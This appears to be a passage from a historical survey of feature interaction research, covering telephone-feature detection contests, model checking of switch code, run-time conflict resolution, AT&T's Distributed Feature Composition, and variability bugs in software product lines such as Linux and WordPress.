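The benchmark's answers were public, so researchers knew what their tools were supposed to find. In 1998 Griffeth and colleagues organized a contest in which entrants had to work out the interactions for themselves. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) describes the task as using automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features at the requirements stage.

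The contest had two phases, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). The organizers published ten features on 15 February 1998 and asked for results by 15 July. They then released two more, and entrants had until 1 August to analyse these together with the original ten. The short deadline tested whether a method could handle new features quickly, as telephone companies needed. Six contestants submitted entries.

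Each entrant received an English description and a diagram of every feature, along with a model of the network. The model contained telephones, a switch, a computer that ran Intelligent Network features, and a billing system. A committee listed the valid interactions, meaning those it believed existed between the features as the contest defined them.

The prize for best tool went to Lutess, a testing tool from Grenoble that du Bousquet and her colleagues developed. Lutess connects three components: a generator that produces users' actions, a simulator of the telephone system, and an oracle that checks whether the properties still hold. At each step the generator picks a random action from those physically possible, so a user cannot hang up twice without lifting the handset in between. The simulated system responds, the oracle checks the properties, and the generator uses the response to determine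 which actions are possible next.

Purely random simulated users behave oddly. With four phones, for example, a user dials his own number one time in four. The testers could instead make some actions more likely, set out a typical sequence of events for the generator to follow, or steer it towards situations that might break a property. They also had to choose by hand which users subscribed to which features, and a poor choice could hide an interaction.

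Each of the 78 configurations had between five and ten properties and went through about a million test cases. The testing also exposed mistakes in the specifications, such as a missing transition in a diagram and an expected message that the system never sent.

One of the interactions Lutess found involves number delivery and call forwarding. A forwards calls to B, and both subscribe to number delivery. The simulated call goes as follows:

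1. C dials A's number while B's line is free.
2. A's number delivery reacts to the dialling of A's number and shows C's number on A's display.
3. Forwarding diverts the call, and B's phone rings.
4. Nobody has dialled B's number, so B's number delivery does not react and B's display stays blank.
5. The oracle reports two violations, because A's phone shows a number without ringing and B's rings without showing one.

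The event that triggers number delivery is at fault because its design assumes that the phone someone dials is the phone that will ring. Bredereke found that forwarding breaks this assumption. Du Bousquet used two rules for combining active features, and she detected more interactions with the rule that merges their outputs than with the rule that gives one feature priority.

Du Bousquet reports that Lutess, the best tool in the contest, found 83 interactions, of which three quarters were valid and 14 were invalid, and that it missed 19. The figures don't quite agree, since 14 is well under a quarter of 83, so they don't give a single success rate.

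She traces both kinds of error mainly to the properties. The invalid interactions came mostly from requirements that her team had read into the English descriptions, as with the charges for Teen Line. The missed interactions came from properties that were inadequate to reveal them. For example, no property covered when a call ends, so the oracle had no rule for recognizing some of the conflicts with call waiting.

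It was also hard to know when to stop testing. A million cases without a violation could mean that the features were compatible, or that the generator had rarely activated both. Du Bousquet added monitors that counted how often each feature was used, so that she could discount tests that had hardly exercised a feature.

### The same models under a model checker

A model checker could in principle settle these doubts, so du Bousquet applied one called Lesar to her models. She chose 12 pairs of features in order of increasing size and ran them on the same type of computer, which had 128 megabytes of memory. For four of the pairs, Lesar ran out of memory or time before it could build the model it needed. Lutess had found 12 interactions in the 12 pairs. Lesar found six of them, and the other six were in the four pairs it could not model.

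Even the simplest pairs required more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions, although the diagram of number delivery has only two states and four transitions. The size of the diagrams did not predict where Lesar would fail. It could build the model for two copies of the largest diagram, a cellular phone feature with 21 states, but not for two copies of call forwarding, which has 16. The pairs that failed with four users also failed with three.

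When Lesar did finish, its results were stronger because it could prove a property for every possible choice of subscribers, whereas Lutess had to test one choice at a time. Lesar could also find faults quickly. In a model with two copies of forwarding when busy, it found an interaction after exploring fewer than 100 states, but then ran out of memory while trying to prove the remaining properties.

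In one case Lesar proved a property that was false of the telephone system, because du Bousquet's description of the users ruled out actions that real users could take. The property failed once she corrected the description. Lesar also would not detect a missing transition unless some property concerned it. She concluded that engineers should simulate their assumptions before they trust a proof, and that testing was better suited to detecting interactions than model checking. Her comparison supports this for one set of models and one model checker.

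### The contest of 2000

*Second Feature Interaction Contest* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) set the task for a further contest at the 2000 workshop in Glasgow. The first contest had covered only interactions between pairs of features. The organizers now also encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features, and hoped the results would form a catalogue. The contest's second phase added call transfer and group ringing, which makes several phones ring for one call.

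According to the announcement of the Second Feature Interaction Contest, the judges were to count the valid interactions each tool found and the features an entrant could express in the tool's language. The second criterion addresses a weakness that Au and Atlee's results had exposed: a tool cannot find an interaction involving a feature that its language cannot express.

The contest attracted several entries. Calder and colleagues, three of whom were on its committee, report that entrants in the two contests found unexpected interactions. This is better evidence than most case studies of the period, which usually tested a method on interactions its designers already knew. But it does not show what share of the interactions the tools found, or how many false alarms they raised.

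In *Formal Approaches for Detecting Feature Interactions*, Yoneda, Kawauchi and colleagues evaluated a later detection system against a benchmark based on the 1998 workshop and applied the system to internet telephony.

### PathStar: checking the code of a commercial switch

The contests used small models that researchers had built for the purpose. In the main industrial case of the period, Holzmann and Smith checked the C code that processed calls in Lucent's new telephone switch, the PathStar access server.

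Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm, had earlier used a tool that checked programs written in a restricted form of SDL, a specification language for telecommunications. According to Holzmann's *Logic Verification of ANSI-C code with SPIN*, the tool, used from 1988 to 1993, worked, but the restrictions were too strict for everyday programming. For PathStar, the researchers let programmers write ordinary C, with special markers for the main states of a call. A program then extracted a model from the code and passed it to SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs.

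A literal translation of the code would have had far too many states. Holzmann describes how a later version of the extraction tool reduces them with a table that pairs program statements with simpler replacements. For example, the program may store the number of seconds left on a timer when the property being checked depends only on whether the timer is running. The model keeps only "running" or "not running". After the program subtracts a second, the model allows both possibilities, because without the count it can't determine whether the timer has reached zero.

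The table can treat a test the same way. If the program checks whether a device is busy, the model can allow both results, and a property that holds in the model then holds whichever is true of the real device. But the model may contain runs that the program could never make, so an engineer may have to rule out a false alarm. The user can also fix the result, for instance by assuming the device is always busy. This makes the search smaller, but its findings apply only to that case.

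SPIN can search a model exhaustively or make a best effort within a limit on time and memory. Holzmann writes that with about 64 megabytes and up to ten minutes, even a best-effort search usually has only a small chance of missing a violation. Such a search does not prove that the property being checked holds.

The researchers began with a prototype in August 1998 and repeated the extraction and checking every few days for 18 months, as the programmers changed the code. They checked each version against a library of general requirements for call processing. Holzmann calls this the largest application of model checking to C source code known to him and his colleagues. Repeating the extraction also kept the model up to date, whereas hand-written models often go out of date when programmers change the software.

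Engineers used the system, FeaVer, through a web browser. According to *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000), it kept a database of requirements and the latest results, and usually began to report errors within minutes of the start of a full check. Each report showed either the messages exchanged between parts of the system or the path through the source code. An engineer could therefore try a correction and soon see whether the violation was gone. The Bell Labs account names early detection of potential feature interactions as a main strength of FeaVer, because they are hard to find with ordinary testing.

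PathStar shows that model checking could handle commercial call-processing software, although du Bousquet's model checker had failed on pairs of small diagrams. Besides using a different tool, Holzmann and his colleagues removed detail irrelevant to a requirement and could accept a less than exhaustive search. Du Bousquet avoided most simplifications to keep her simulation programs unchanged.

The PathStar results are hard to compare with the contest scores. Holzmann reports that the method was thorough and quickly caught a class of software defects, but the switch came with no independent list of valid interactions for counting misses. FeaVer also checked the code only against the requirements in its database. If the database had lacked a rule about when a call ends, FeaVer could have missed the same kind of conflict that Lutess did.

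## From the 1990s to the end of the 2000s: resolving conflicts during calls and designing networks that order features

Engineers use testing tools and model checkers to look for interactions before a company deploys its features, while there is still time to rewrite a specification. Some researchers instead worked on software that detects and resolves conflicts in the network during a call. Calder and colleagues point out that this software works on the real system, so nobody has to build a model, and that it can handle features added later and old switches whose documentation is missing. The drawbacks are that it adds processing to live calls and has to resolve each conflict immediately, with whatever information is available.

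### Tables of known conflicts

Many of these designs include a feature manager, a program that can observe and control calls. The Intelligent Network standard defined only a basic one, which prevented more than one service from being active in the same segment of a call. Researchers wanted compatible features to run together, and the simplest way to allow this is to give the manager a table.

In a design by Homayoon and Singh, the table describes how pairs of features relate, and the manager checks the state of one feature before it allows the other. Take Nancy, who is on the phone and has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy:

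1. John calls, and the switch reports that Nancy's line is busy.
2. Call waiting responds and becomes active on her line.
3. Forwarding tries to respond too. The manager looks up the pair and finds that forwarding may not start while call waiting is active.
4. The manager refuses forwarding, and Nancy hears the call-waiting tone.

Cain (1992) used the table earlier in the process. His manager passes an event only to features that the table lists as compatible. Fritsche (1995) gave the manager a description of each feature's "role", meaning its effect on a device such as a phone. If another feature changes the device in a way that violates the role, the manager looks up the remedy in a matrix that engineers filled in beforehand.

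Descriptions of single features are easier to maintain than tables of pairs because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features, but someone has to write the entries for both. A table of pairs holds only conflicts that engineers have already found. It automates the use of the telephone companies' catalogues, but engineers still have to compile them.

### Recording each feature alone

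Engineers can also collect the information by observation. Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in an isolated environment and stored a "signature" of its behaviour in a database. A manager in the live network then used the signatures to detect and resolve interactions. Aggoun and Combes (1997) similarly proposed a passive observer that gathers information before deployment and an active observer that uses it during calls.

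This method needs no specification, so engineers can even record a whole undocumented switch as if it were one feature. But they have to store the signatures centrally, and the store grows with every new feature. They also need access to each feature and have to exercise it thoroughly, because a recording contains only the behavior they observed.

### Trying the alternatives and undoing them

Marples and Magill (1998) built a manager that needs no information about the features in advance. It uses only the messages in the network, and it registers an interaction when more than one feature attempts to handle the same event. To find out what the options are, it carries out a response provisionally and then either undoes it ("rolls back") or makes it permanent ("commits"). For Nancy's line, the sequence would be roughly this:

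1. The manager offers the busy event to Nancy's features, and two of them respond.
2. Call waiting's response is ringing for John and a tone for Nancy. The manager stores this outcome and rolls back.
3. Forwarding's response is to send the call to Nancy's office. The manager stores this outcome too, and rolls back again.
4. The manager commits to the outcome from the feature with the higher precedence.

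The rule for detecting a conflict is general, so it applies to features that nobody has described to the manager. But it detects a conflict only when two features respond to the same event. On its own, it would miss the case where B's forwarding sends A's call to a number on A's blocked list, because screening responds to the dialled number and forwarding responds to the busy line. It would also miss the case where call waiting suppresses the busy message that automatic callback needs, because callback never receives an event to respond to.

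Choosing an outcome is harder than noticing the conflict, because the messages do not show what Nancy wants. Marples and Magill relied on a simple order of precedence. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), whose doctoral thesis aimed to automate the choice, calls their resolution method "essentially manual". He and Calder's group worked on general rules that do not mention particular features. In *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, Kolberg, Magill and colleagues judged that the information available during a call is too limited to resolve conflicts. Their project, partly funded by Mitel and Citel, ran from 1998 to 2001 and investigated how to combine run-time methods with analysis done beforehand.

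Many run-time designs ended the call when they found a conflict. Calder and colleagues partly defend this, arguing that a single call costs very little, so ending it at most annoys the users, whereas an elaborate algorithm takes time and may still produce a confusing result. The argument is reasonable for most calls but not for a call to 911.

### Features that negotiate

Griffeth and Velthuijsen (1994) represented features and resources by agents, programs that pursue goals and can exchange proposals. A conflict is resolved when the agents reach a goal that all of them accept. Suppose that A wants to withhold her number and B wants to know who is calling. Their agents might proceed as follows:

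1. A's agent proposes a call that displays no number.
2. B's agent rejects this and proposes displaying the number.
3. A's agent rejects that and proposes displaying A's name instead.
4. B's agent accepts, and B's phone rings.

Agents can negotiate directly or through a negotiator, which may suggest solutions that worked in the past. They can also leave the decision entirely to an arbitrator. Griffeth and Velthuijsen focused on using a negotiator and implemented this approach on the experimental Touring Machine platform, but Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report on how well it worked.

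Buhr and colleagues (1998) had agents write to a shared data space, called a blackboard, where other agents could change what they had written. Mitel used this technique in a product called MediaPath. Amer and colleagues (2000) added ratings. Each agent rates how desirable a goal is, from 0 to 100, and adjusts the rating as the call proceeds and other agents give theirs. When events conflict, the one with the highest value takes precedence.

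Negotiation can produce a compromise that no table lists, such as showing A's name without her number. But programmers still have to work out in advance which outcomes defeat which goals, because otherwise an agent has no basis for rejecting a proposal. Ratings are also a problem when the agents come from rival companies, because each company has a reason to rate its own feature at 100. Features in the existing telephone network could hardly communicate with each other, so an operator would have had to change the network before using negotiation.

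### Why competitors would not supply the information

These methods appeared while governments were opening telephone networks to competition, which let independent companies sell services on networks they did not own. Kolberg and Magill warned that some services might arrive without specifications. They also observed that very few research methods had been put into practice, because researchers had often overlooked business questions.

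A company has little reason to show its rivals how its services work. A table of feature pairs requires details from both makers. Recording how a feature behaves alone requires a working copy of it before deployment, and negotiation requires companies to agree on a common way of expressing goals and reveal their own. Even a list of the services in use would go out of date as companies added new ones. Marples and Magill's manager needs none of this, but it also has the least information for choosing an outcome.

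According to Calder and colleagues, Kolberg and Kimbler argued that most known methods still work among services from one provider. When the services come from different providers, only run-time methods that need no detailed knowledge of them still work.

### Distributed Feature Composition

A company that controls all its features can also decide in advance how they combine. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave designed an architecture for this. According to the project's web page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, they had the idea in December 1996 and published the original paper in October 1998.

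Each feature is a separate program called a box, and a call passes through a chain of boxes on its way from one phone to the other. According to Bond, Cheung and colleagues in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, a box must be able to perform its function without help, must be unobservable when it has nothing to do, as though it were not in the chain, and must contain no information about what is at the other end of its connections. A separate router assembles the chain one box at a time. It chooses each box using the addresses of the caller and the person called, the features they subscribe to, an order of precedence, and the history of the call so far, which travels in the setup signal.

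Zave mentions a conflict between call blocking and voice mail that shows why the order matters. Bob's call blocking plays a ringing sound to callers on a list without ringing any phone. He also has voice mail, which answers when nobody picks up. Alice is on the list. Suppose that voice mail comes first in the chain:

1. Alice dials Bob's number, and the router sends her setup signal to the voice mail box.
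2. Voice mail has nothing to do yet and passes the signal on. The router sends it to the blocking box.
3. Blocking finds Alice on the list. It returns a ringing sound and does not continue the call, so Bob's phone stays silent.
4. The ringing goes on until voice mail treats the call as unanswered and offers to take a message.

Both boxes have worked correctly, but Bob now has a message from someone he blocked. If blocking comes first, it stops the setup signal before the router can add voice mail to the chain, and Alice hears ringing until she gives up. If Bob has not blocked the caller, blocking has no observable effect, so both orders give the same result.

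The chain also determines which feature responds to an ambiguous switch-hook flash. The box nearer the phone receives the flash first, and the other box receives it only if the first passes it on. Developers can also add a box without rewriting the others. But they still have to work out which order people want, because the architecture doesn't flag an unwanted order, such as the one that lets Alice leave a message.

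Reordering one person's boxes does not resolve some conflicts between different people's features. In another of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and his forwarding feature replaces the caller's address with his own because he is responsible for that part of the call. Carol has blocked Alice, but when Alice calls Bob, the forwarded call seems to come from Bob, so Carol's phone rings. If Carol misses the call and uses call return, the switch dials Bob's number, and Bob's forwarding sends the call back to her.

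Zave's annotated list of papers, *About Feature Interaction*, shows how much work remained after the original design. In 2004 she published principles for features that change addresses, and conventions for coordinating them across the network. A 2007 paper dealt with features that use the voice channel for signals. For example, Alice asks a conference server to call her at an address with a Find Me feature, which plays "please wait while I locate Alice for you". The server treats the announcement as an answer, asks for a PIN, gets none, and hangs up before Alice can reach a phone. Zave's method eliminated some of these interactions and left others for future work. In her list, she describes the most difficult and mysterious category as interactions among features that act during a call or involve several people or devices. She didn't publish a scheme for managing them until 2011.

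### What AT&T deployed

AT&T used the architecture for CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers. Within two months of starting, the team delivered eleven advanced features for the first customer trial, including voice mail, ten-way calling and the ability to move a call to another phone midway. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes.

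Bond and colleagues analysed interactions while they were still writing requirements and code, and they report very few bugs in the features. Most maintenance problems came from connecting their software to other internet telephony equipment, which was immature. They struggled with the system's speed throughout the project but eventually made it comparable to that of the alternatives. They write that the industry, including AT&T, saw the architecture as "a radical and unpopular technology" because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards.

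AT&T's next system was a teleconferencing service for its own staff, which carried millions of user minutes each working day. In *Experience with modularity in an advanced teleconferencing service deployment*, Cheung and Smith (2009) compare a design for such a service based on an early implementation of Distributed Feature Composition with one based on SIP Servlet, a standard programming interface for internet telephony. The two designs had the same goals but were very different, so how a team divides a service into modules depends partly on the framework it uses. The SIP Servlet standard later incorporated the Distributed Feature Composition architecture.

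This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test on a few known conflicts, because paying customers used the system. But the evidence comes from the people who built the system, who don't report how many interactions they missed, and AT&T controlled every box.

### Precedence rules in commercial switches

Ordinary switch makers settled conflicts more simply. Cisco's *System Description Release 4.4* (2007), the manual for the BTS 10200 switch, has a chapter on feature interactions. The switch follows a standard model of a call with fixed points at which features can start. If several of a subscriber's features apply at the same point, a precedence table determines which one runs. A second table lists inhibitions, cases in which the current state of one feature disables others. The following rules come from the two tables.

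| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A call arrives | Rejecting selected callers comes before forwarding |
| A call arrives | Unconditional forwarding comes before do not disturb |
| The line is busy | Call waiting comes before forwarding when busy |
| The user flashes the switch-hook | Call transfer comes before three-way calling |
| A 911 call is in progress | The switch ignores flashes and disables call waiting |

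The telephone company that buys the switch cannot change either table. According to the manual, the company should be able to explain to its subscribers which feature takes precedence.

The rule for call waiting and forwarding resembles the one in mobile networks. The switch forwards a call only if it can't offer call waiting, for instance because another call is already waiting or Nancy is still dialling. The manual also covers the Bellcore benchmark's conflict between three-way calling and 911.

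Some footnotes show the limits of ranking features in pairs. Normally, anonymous call rejection takes priority over unconditional forwarding, and distinctive ringing takes priority over both. If a subscriber has all three, however, forwarding comes first. Under these rules, if a subscriber who forwards her calls and rejects anonymous ones added distinctive ringing, anonymous calls would start going through to the forwarding number. Someone who knew only the rules for pairs would not predict this. According to another footnote, if do not disturb and forwarding when busy are both active, the switch forwards every call, whether or not the line is busy.

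Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012) gives its rules as a list. On a single-line phone, the system refuses call waiting if another call is already waiting, or if automatic callback or either of two features that protect data calls is active. Group members who can normally answer each other's phones cannot pick up a waiting call.

These manuals continue the feature-by-feature method of the 1980s, which was practical because a single manufacturer defined the features on its switch. The tables help less when the conflicting feature belongs to someone on another company's network.

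### Internet telephony

Internet telephony removed some of the old causes of feature interactions. A user's device can send an explicit request to transfer a call instead of relying on hook flashes and tones that have several meanings. Devices can indicate what they support, and a telephone can reject a fax call automatically. New addresses cost almost nothing, so each person in a household can have one, with others for work or for a particular device. Lennox and Schulzrinne expected interactions within a single device, or among devices under one organization's control, to remain much the same, and they expected the old methods to keep working for them.

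Features spread across several organizations posed a separate problem. A reasonably experienced programmer could now build a simple service in hours, possibly without considering other services. The phone itself kept track of the call, so the network could no longer keep an emergency call open after the caller hung up. Servers in the network could not ordinarily detect a # pressed during a conversation, because the sound travelled directly between the phones.

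The new network also had new features that could conflict. In request forking, a server sends one call to several phones at once, connects the first to answer, and cancels the rest. Suppose the person called is at her office, and her home phone forwards to voice mail:

1. The server sends the call to both phones.
2. The office phone starts to ring, and the home phone's forwarding passes the other copy of the call to voice mail.
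3. Voice mail answers first because it is automatic.
4. The server connects the caller to voice mail and cancels the ringing at the office.

The caller can never reach her, although she is sitting beside a working phone. Lennox and Schulzrinne call this a cooperative interaction, because everyone involved wants the call to succeed. They proposed that callers state their intentions in the request, such as reaching a human rather than voice mail. This requires everyone to use the same vocabulary. They point out that a request to reach only the family goldfish is useless if the receiving system has no category for goldfish.

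In adversarial interactions, the people involved want different things. For example, if B blocks A, A can call from a new address. Verified identities would make this harder, but only if B also refused every unverified call, which was impractical in 2000. An organization can block outgoing calls at its server, but a user's device can bypass the server by contacting the other device directly. Lennox and Schulzrinne concluded that such a block needs a firewall, which restricts the underlying internet connection.

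They also proposed services that would call a customer under various conditions to check that her features worked as she wished. This would test the features where they run, without needing a complete description of them, but it could find only problems that occurred under the conditions tested.

Independent services could now exchange much richer messages, which made negotiation more practical than it had been on the old network. But as Calder and colleagues warned, a shared message format does not prevent interactions. Two services can correctly interpret every field in each other's messages and still have incompatible goals. Preventing such conflicts would require specifications of what each service is intended to do, which are complex and hard to obtain.

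### The verdict of 2003

In a review published in 2003, Calder and colleagues asked whether all this research had made significant progress. They tabulated 18 techniques from software engineering. Researchers had tried four of them at industrial scale and nine in case studies, and reported no experiments for the other five. A similar table of ten run-time approaches listed experimental results for only five. The Touring Machine and MediaPath seemed to be the only industrial implementations of run-time methods.

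Most experiments were also small and used interactions that the researchers already knew about. Finding a known conflict shows that a method works, but researchers wanted to find new ones. Calder and colleagues wrote that the "pessimistic answer" was that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far".

They did not think this was the whole truth. The progress they could document was mostly in understanding. Formal methods had greatly clarified the problem, especially how new features cancel existing behaviour. Researchers had better tools and notations than a decade earlier, and the two detection contests had produced some unexpected results. Companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so Calder and colleagues assumed that industry had adopted some of the research without saying so. That may be right, but it is hard to check.

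Calder and colleagues were puzzled that the major conferences were receiving fewer papers about run-time methods, which seemed the best suited to a market with many vendors. They speculated that companies had handled their problems at the design stage and that changing the network cost too much. But they predicted that run-time methods would become more important, because services from different companies would increasingly run together for the first time on the network. They favoured hybrids, in which analysis beforehand produces guidelines for a manager that acts during calls. One such guideline might be that a service offering a certain message is likely to interact with a service offering another particular message.

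Calder and colleagues asked who is responsible when services from different companies do not work together, a question they considered more fundamental than any technique. It could be the companies that provide the services, the vendors that supplied them, the network operator or even the users. The answer affects where to put the software that handles conflicts. If the network operator is responsible, the software probably belongs in the interface that the operator offers to other companies. If the service providers are responsible, each service may need its own. Calder and colleagues expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to decide who is responsible.

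The workshops continued, with a seventh in 2003. By 2000, their proceedings had changed title from "Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems" to "Feature Interactions in Telecommunications and Software Systems". Researchers who build families of programs from optional features also took up the subject, and Thüm was still presenting definitions of the problem at one of their meetings in 2026.

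## The 2000s to the present: software product lines and the testing of feature combinations

Subscribers turn features on and off within a telephone switch's single program, whereas the developers of a software product line select features before the program is built. They keep one body of code with optional parts and build a separate program for each selection of features. The Linux kernel works this way, with more than 16,000 options. Much product-line software is public, so researchers could look up bugs that developers had fixed and count how many features it took to trigger each one, which was seldom possible with commercial switches.

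### One body of code, many programs

In C, developers often mark optional code with instructions to the preprocessor, a tool that edits the source text before the compiler translates it. Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, give a tiny example with two options, INCR and DECR. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
int x = 1;
#ifdef INCR
x = x + 1;
#endif
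#ifdef DECR
x = x - 1;
#endif
printf("%d\n", 2 / x);
```

If INCR is off, the preprocessor deletes the line that adds one, so that line is never compiled. Each of the two options can be on or off, so together they give four programs.

| INCR | DECR | Value of x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | prints 2 |
| on | off | 2 | prints 1 |
| on | on | 1 | prints 2 |
| off | on | 0 | division by zero |

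Abal and colleagues use the term "variability bug" for a bug that occurs only in some configurations. This bug occurs only when DECR is on and INCR is off, so a developer who built the program only with every setting on would never see it.

A feature model is a set of rules about which combinations of features developers may build. A rule can make one feature require another, or forbid two features from appearing in the same program. Here the rule "DECR requires INCR" would exclude the fourth program and leave three. The faulty line would still be in the source, but no permitted program would reach it with x equal to zero.

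A developer could also fix the bug by changing the code to handle zero. Another option is to change the mapping, which determines which options include each line of code, so that the subtraction happens only when both options are on. Under the new rule, customers cannot select DECR alone, whereas under the new mapping they can, but it does nothing.

Feature models can considerably reduce the number of combinations to test. A small product line for controlling elevators, which researchers use as a benchmark, has six features and so 64 possible selections, but its feature model allows only 20 products. However, developers can forbid a combination only after they have recognised it as bad, and a rule can itself cause problems. A Linux developer once fixed a build error by making a chip driver depend on another option, IRQ_DOMAIN. As a result, any kernel with the driver also included code that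 followed a pointer, but the driver filled in that pointer only if a third option, OF_IRQ, was on. With OF_IRQ off, the kernel followed an empty pointer. Another developer later removed the rule and corrected the mapping.

### Code that belongs to two features

Some code is needed only when two optional features are both present. Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues (2017), in *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions*, describe an audio streaming system in which one option adds metadata, such as a description of the content, and another encrypts the stream. With both options on, the system should encrypt the metadata too. In outline, the code might be:

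```
#ifdef ADDMETADATA
data = describe(stream);
#ifdef ENCRYPT
data = encrypt(data);
#endif
send(data);
#endif
```

The line of code that encrypts the metadata doesn't belong entirely to either feature. If the metadata feature includes it unconditionally, a program without encryption won't compile, because there is no encryption function to call. If the encryption feature includes it, the line has nothing to encrypt in a program without metadata. If neither feature includes it, both pass their own tests, but the system sends unencrypted metadata alongside an encrypted stream.

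This is the optional feature problem. Developers can nest one condition inside the other, as above, or put the line in a small third module that the build includes only when both features are selected. With nesting, whoever maintains the metadata feature has to know about encryption. Separate modules keep the two features apart, but there may be many of them, because any pair of optional features might need its own. Developers can also make metadata require encryption, which is simple but rules out a product with metadata and no encryption that some customers may have wanted.

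Encrypting the metadata is an interaction the designers want. Two features can also change each other's effect on performance without any extra code. In Kolesnikov and colleagues' example, the system can serve 100 listeners at once. Compression or encryption alone reduces this number by 15, but together they reduce it by only 20, because compressed data take less time to encrypt.

### Two plugins and one blog post

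The developers of a product line can see all its features, but the owner of a WordPress blog combines plugins whose authors may never have heard of each other. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two plugins that rewrite the text of a post. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces the characters ":]" with a smiley. Because the weather tag ends in ":]", the result depends on which plugin runs first.

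If the weather plugin runs first:

1. It finds the complete tag and replaces it with the report.
2. The smiley plugin looks for ":]", finds none in the tag's place, and changes nothing there.

If the smiley plugin runs first:

1. It finds ":]" at the end of the tag and replaces those two characters with a smiley.
2. The weather plugin looks for the complete tag and cannot find it.
3. Readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley.

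Each plugin works as intended on the text it receives. As with call blocking and voice mail in AT&T's architecture, someone who knows about the conflict can prevent it by setting the order in which the plugins run.

Kästner and colleagues argue that better specifications could not easily have prevented the conflict between the plugins. If each plugin's specification required the original post as input, nobody could use the two together, because the second plugin always receives text that the first may have changed. If each specification instead allowed for any earlier change, it could guarantee almost nothing about what happens to the words the blogger typed, since another plugin might already have removed them. Someone has to examine the particular combination, and there are far too many plugins for anyone to examine every combination.

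*The Co-evolution of the WordPress Platform and Its Plugins* (2023) reports that users often face incompatibilities, which discourage them from upgrading WordPress and their plugins. One website crashed after its owner upgraded to the latest version of WordPress, because a plugin was incompatible with it.

### Running many configurations at once

Testing every combination of a website's 50 optional plugins separately would take 2⁵⁰ runs, more than a million billion. Most of those runs would repeat the same work, because a plugin usually affects only a small part of what the program does. *Exploring variability-aware execution for testing plugin-based web applications* (Nguyen, Kästner and Nguyen, 2014) describes an interpreter that reduces this repetition by running a test for all the configurations together. It executes shared code once and splits execution only where a value depends on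 the configuration.

The INCR and DECR program shows how this works:

1. The interpreter sets x to 1, once, for all four configurations.
2. At the first optional line it stores two values for x: 2 if INCR is on and 1 if it is off.
3. At the second optional line it updates both. Now x is 2 with only INCR, 0 with only DECR, and 1 with both or neither.
4. It divides 2 by each of the three values, and reports an error under the condition "INCR off and DECR on".

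The report includes the exact condition for the failure, which a tester who ran the configurations one by one would have to work out afterwards. The interpreter saves work in step 3, where two configurations with the same value merge again. With four configurations the saving is trivial. But if twenty options each change a different variable, the interpreter needs only 40 values, while testing every configuration separately would take more than a million runs. If all twenty change the same text in different ways, few values merge and much of the saving is lost.

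Nguyen and colleagues tried this on WordPress and covered 2⁵⁰ configurations within seven minutes. They found two conflicts between plugins, one new and one that a user had recently reported on a WordPress forum. The speed suggests that most plugins have no effect on most of the program. But each run follows one test case, so it can find the weather conflict only if the test includes a post with a weather tag.

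Other tools apply the same idea without running the program. Kolesnikov and colleagues used one that reads the source code with its optional parts still marked, and lists the calls from one feature to another and the options each call needs. For the streaming system, such a tool would report that the metadata feature calls the encryption function only when both options are on. It may also list calls that never happen when the program runs, since it works only from the source code.

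Smaller systems can be tested in every configuration. JHipster, a generator for web applications, has about 26,000 configurations. A team tested all of them on 80 machines, which took 4,376 hours of machine time in total, and just over a third failed. One bug can cause thousands of these failures, so the result does not mean that JHipster had thousands of bugs. For example, if two options can be switched on or off independently but don't work together, the quarter of configurations that include both will fail.

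### How many options a Linux bug needs

In *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski collected real bugs from the kernel's public history of changes. The 2017 study brought the Linux total to 43 and added 55 bugs from the Apache web server, the BusyBox collection of Unix utilities, and Marlin, which controls 3D printers. For each bug, Abal and colleagues worked out which options had to be on or off for it to appear.

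| Options needed | Linux | Other three systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 55 | 98 |

In Linux, 35 of the 43 bugs depended on at least two options, compared with 22 of the 55 in the other systems. Of all 98 bugs, 22 depended on three or more options.

One of the three-option bugs in BusyBox resembles the telephone cases. Its small web server has options for compressing pages and for asking visitors for a password. With both turned on, along with a third option concerning memory, the server could label an error message as compressed when it was not. In one of the five-option bugs, a debugging feature modifies the running kernel's code, but on certain processors the kernel left that code write-protected.

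The way Abal and colleagues selected the bugs affects what we can conclude from the table. They searched for changes whose descriptions or contents mentioned configuration options, then read those that seemed to fix bugs. They gave low priority to very complicated changes and left out any bug whose path to failure they could not reconstruct. The collection also includes only bugs that somebody had noticed, reported and fixed. This selection probably favours simple bugs, although the search for mentions of options may favour bugs in which the options are conspicuous. Abal and colleagues say that their counts describe the collection and do not estimate how common each kind of bug is.

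The collection also excludes bugs that occur in every configuration, so it does not show what share of all bugs are interactions. That share can be small. One year of fault reports for Drupal, another system for building websites from optional modules, contained 378 faults in single features and 11 that two features triggered together.

The compiler would have caught 42 of the 98 bugs if anyone had compiled the configurations that contained them. These bugs included calls to functions that didn't exist in those configurations and variables that were never used in them. Developers had accepted the code, presumably because they had compiled it only in other configurations.

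The bugs were also spread across 155 options, 139 of which appeared in only one bug each. A tester therefore could not have concentrated on a short list of troublesome options, as telephone engineers might with call forwarding. At least 30 of the Linux bugs involved an option from a different part of the kernel than the faulty code. Most Linux developers work on only one part, so they may not know that the option exists.

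### How many conditions a failure needs

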